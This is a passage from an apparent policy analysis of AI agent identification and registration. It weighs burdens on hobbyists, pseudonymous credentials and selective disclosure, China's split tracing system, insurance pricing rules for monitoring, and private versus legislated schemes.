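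Some requirements are hard to meet for reasons other than money. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required bots to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, partly so that Cloudflare could find them in its samples of traffic. That minimum no longer appears in Cloudflare's rules. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticized Cloudflare for also removing bots whose traffic dropped off, but accepted that this worked as quality control for Cloudflare's customers. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026) proposes tying each identity to a security chip where one is available and giving agents without a chip a lower level of trust.

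| Requirement | Travel company | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests a day (Cloudflare's old rule) | Easy to meet | At 180 requests a week, she falls short by a factor of about 40 |
| A vLEI | Yearly fees | She has to form a business first |
| Registration with the FTC (Warner's draft) | One registration covers all its customers | She has to register even if she is the only user |
| A security chip (proposed IETF register) | A small expense | Her laptop may have one, but otherwise she starts with less trust |

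Registration is a particular problem for open-source agents because the person who writes the software usually doesn't run it. If 10,000 people each ran their own copy, Warner's draft would treat each of them as a provider. Together they would have to file 10,000 registrations to use the large platforms, while a company serving 10,000 customers would file one. The FTC could keep the form short by letting people vouch for themselves, but the agency would still have up to 180 days to evaluate each registration.

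Staying unregistered can also disadvantage someone whose agent behaves well. Edge Network's *Verified agents*, the instructions for a product that separates humans from bots, promises that the product will always treat anonymous automation "aggressively". The instructions call declaring an identity the "fast path" and openly describe this as an incentive.

Criminals could exploit an exemption for small operators by splitting their purchases across many accounts. If operators making fewer than 100 purchases a month didn't have to register, a fraudster with 1,000 accounts could make 99,000 purchases a month without registering. The IETF proposal would make this more expensive, because 1,000 identities would require 1,000 devices. At €20 a chip, the fraudster would pay €20,000, while a hobbyist might pay nothing. But the proposal also accepts virtual chips, which may be cheaper to obtain in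 bulk.

An exemption based on risk is harder to abuse. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) note that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash, and suggest treating agents the same way. An unregistered agent could read public pages and make small, refundable purchases, but would need an ID to transfer money or order dangerous biological material. The hobbyist could then compare fares without registering, and splitting one agent into a thousand wouldn't give a fraudster access to bank transfers.

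### What websites could learn by comparing notes

An identifier can reveal what someone does across many services even if it doesn't contain their name. Suppose the sales manager's agent uses the number 7Q2 everywhere. An airline records the agent buying a ticket to Lisbon, a recruitment site records it sending a CV to a rival firm, and a clinic records it asking about a prescription. Anyone who obtained all three records could match them by that number, and the ticket would supply her name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that this is hard to avoid because the traceability auditors need also allows tracking across services.

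Identification is already moving closer to the user. Cloudflare has worked with AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, so that AgentCore customers' agents can sign their own requests and the whole service doesn't appear to websites as one bot. That method doesn't identify individual users, but Cloudflare is now experimenting with giving websites information about the end user so that they can apply their rules to the person ultimately responsible.

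Websites need some way to hold people responsible, but they often don't need to know those people's names. Flanagan points out that a service can check whether an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission. Three techniques make this possible. The manager's trip, an example that builds on Hadfield and colleagues' design, can show how they fit together. That design came out of a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and other organisations.

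1. **Registering.** The manager proves her identity once to an independent registry, which links her to her agent and keeps her name private.
2. **Comparing fares.** The agent searches five airlines and gives each a different pseudonym, along with proof that a verified person is behind it. An airline can recognise the agent when it returns, or block it, but two airlines can't match their records using the pseudonyms.
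3. **Buying the ticket.** The agent finds a fare of €380 and uses selective disclosure, which means proving one fact without showing the rest of a credential. It proves that the manager's permission covers €380 but doesn't reveal her €400 limit, which might tempt the airline to charge €399. She still has to give this airline her name, because the ticket requires it.
4. **Tracing the user after a problem.** Suppose the agent also reserved forty seats with another airline and never paid. That airline knows only a pseudonym. It can block the agent immediately, but to recover its losses it has to ask a court, which can order the registry to reveal the manager's name.

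Using a separate pseudonym for each website protects a user's searches better than her purchases. An airline and a hotel will probably both get her name, card details and email address, which they can use to match her records. An agent's behavior can also identify its user. He et al. give the example of an agent that books one household's appointments. And if websites have to contact the registry every time they check a pseudonym, the registry learns which websites she uses. It could avoid this by issuing signed credentials that websites can check on their own.

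Selective disclosure is hard to combine with existing identity standards and legal requirements, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. People can't approve every disclosure when an agent makes thousands of decisions, so they would have to set rules in advance. Selective disclosure also doesn't prevent unravelling. If websites offered better terms to agents that proved more, the manager might feel she had to reveal her employer, income and travel history.

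Whether legal process protects a person who uses AI agents depends on who can demand their name. China's system divides the information between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security holds people's identities but no record of their agents. The State Information Center holds the records of agents, with each person listed only by a reference number. To get a name, a legal authority has to obtain the reference number from the Center and then ask the Ministry whose it is. Websites never see the name, and a thief who broke into only one agency couldn't connect names to agents.

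He and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The state controls both agencies, and only rules, not technology, keep them separate. If each agency had an independent 10% chance of giving way to an improper request, the chance that both would do so would be 1%. If one official could order both to comply, the chance would rise back to 10%. Nobody has to tell a person that an authority has identified her, and no outside body can currently combine the agencies' logs to check for abuse. The Center can also see which agents belong to the same person, and each agent has a public identifier that stays the same on every website.

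A cryptographic lock could make it impossible to reveal a name unless, say, three of five organisations used their keys. He and his colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their own design. But the state would probably appoint the organisations, and if three of them lost their keys, nobody could reveal a name even under a proper court order.

Anonymity is also expensive for victims. Someone who has lost €300 to an anonymous agent can find its owner only through a legal process, which may cost more than €300. And a trace may lead to someone the culprit paid to register the agent. Requiring operators to post a bond, as Werbach proposes, could help with both problems, because the registry could compensate victims from the bond without revealing anyone's name.

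### Can price rules protect people who refuse?

A rule that allows insurers to reward monitoring but never to penalise refusal may protect nobody, because insurers choose the standard price from which they subtract the discount. For an insurer that breaks even, ignoring its running costs, the relationship is:

*B = C + m × (d − g)*

Here *B* is the standard premium, *C* is the average expected loss before monitoring, *m* is the share of customers who accept monitoring, *d* is their average discount, and *g* is the average amount by which monitoring reduces their losses.

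In the five-operator example with disclosure at €8, *C* was €30, *m* was 0.6, *d* was €25 and *g* was zero, so the standard premium was €45 (30 + 0.6 × 25). A discount-only rule would allow this premium, although operators who refused would pay €15 more than before.

The standard premium stays at €30 only if the average discount is no larger than the average saving from safer behaviour. If monitoring cut the monitored operators' losses by 30%, as it did for volunteer drivers, that saving would be €6. This is less than the €8 cost of disclosure, so few operators would accept monitoring in return for a typical discount. A regulator that froze the standard premium could end the scheme, unless monitoring became cheaper or prevented more harm. Italy's formula wouldn't keep the standard premium down, because its discount also rewards drivers who were already careful.

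Regulators could instead cap the gap between monitored and unmonitored prices. Suppose the cap is €10 and the insurer offers the full discount only to the two safest kinds of operator, who accept it. To break even, the insurer charges them €24 each and everyone else €34.

| Rule, when disclosure costs €8 | Premium of the safest operator | Premium of an operator who refuses | Total paid by all five, including disclosure |
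|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | €10 | €45 | €174 |
| Discounts only, with no limit on the standard premium | €10 | €45 | €174 |
| A €10 cap on the gap | €24 | €34 | €166 |
| A ban on using monitoring data | €30 | €30 | €150 |

The cap protects people who refuse monitoring, but the safest operators pay far more than their own expected losses, so every insurer would want to attract them and avoid riskier operators. A cap would probably need a rule like Italy's that insurers must accept every applicant. In this example, a cap below €8 would also stop anyone from accepting monitoring, because the discount wouldn't cover its cost.

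A ban on using the data protects refusers most, but removes the financial reward for safety. It may also be hard to enforce. Peppet describes American colleges that promised to ignore applicants' finances when deciding whom to admit. They could still favour wealthier students by favouring early applicants, because students who needed to compare financial aid offers were less likely to apply early. An insurer that couldn't use activity logs might similarly favour operators that bought a particular monitoring product.

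Lawmakers could ban only the data that insurers don't need, such as a user's destination or the instructions she gave her agent. The law would have to restrict collection as well as pricing, since GM sold Californians' data even though insurers couldn't use it to set their premiums. If the law also limited discounts to the measured reduction in losses, it would preserve some reward for safety without making people who refuse monitoring pay for it.

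### Private schemes or open legislation?

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that companies can correct their mistakes faster than legislators can. Cloudflare has dropped its minimum traffic rule and reorganised its categories, while Italy was still waiting this year for rules to implement a law it passed in 2017. A private register that treats people badly can also lose members, but a government may keep one long after its purpose has gone. Hadfield and colleagues think their ID system could begin with companies adopting existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body. Even under a voluntary scheme, American consumer protection rules make companies liable for what their agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

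The case for legislation is that people can't leave a scheme they need in order to work or bank. Legislators have to state publicly who must register, what data they must provide and who may see it. Voters can replace those legislators, and courts can enforce the limits. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, compares agent registries to credit bureaus, which also kept files that affected people's access to the economy. It says restraining the bureaus took fifty years and several laws. Legislation can also restrict the gatekeepers without ordering anyone to register, as open-banking rights do in Europe.

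Private schemes may be less reversible than their supporters expect. In the access model, registration would barely fall even if insurers withdrew the discount that had encouraged it, so a requirement can outlast the reason for it. But laws can also expand, and He and colleagues warn that officials may start by tracing people for serious crimes and later do it for minor offences. They recommend independent oversight, regular reviews with expiry dates, and published statistics.

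There is good reason to leave technical details to companies, because details such as how an agent signs a request may need to change every year. An operator's right to know why a gatekeeper refused it doesn't need to change that often, so the need for flexibility is a poor reason to leave out basic rights like this one.

Registers could help settle whether legislation is needed by publishing how many operators they refuse, how many appeal and how many appeals succeed. The case for leaving private schemes alone would be strong if honest operators usually regained access within days, unregistered agents could still do most kinds of business, and gatekeepers dropped requirements that didn't reduce harm. Legislation would look more necessary if small operators disappeared, operators who refused to join paid steadily more even though their risk was the same, or several gatekeepers kept a requirement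 after studies showed it prevented no harm.

Compulsory registers need the same scrutiny, particularly of how often officials look people up and why. He and his colleagues plan to report how many traces the Chinese system carries out, if the government lets them publish the figure. They warn that even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the system deters misuse or that hardly anyone uses it yet.
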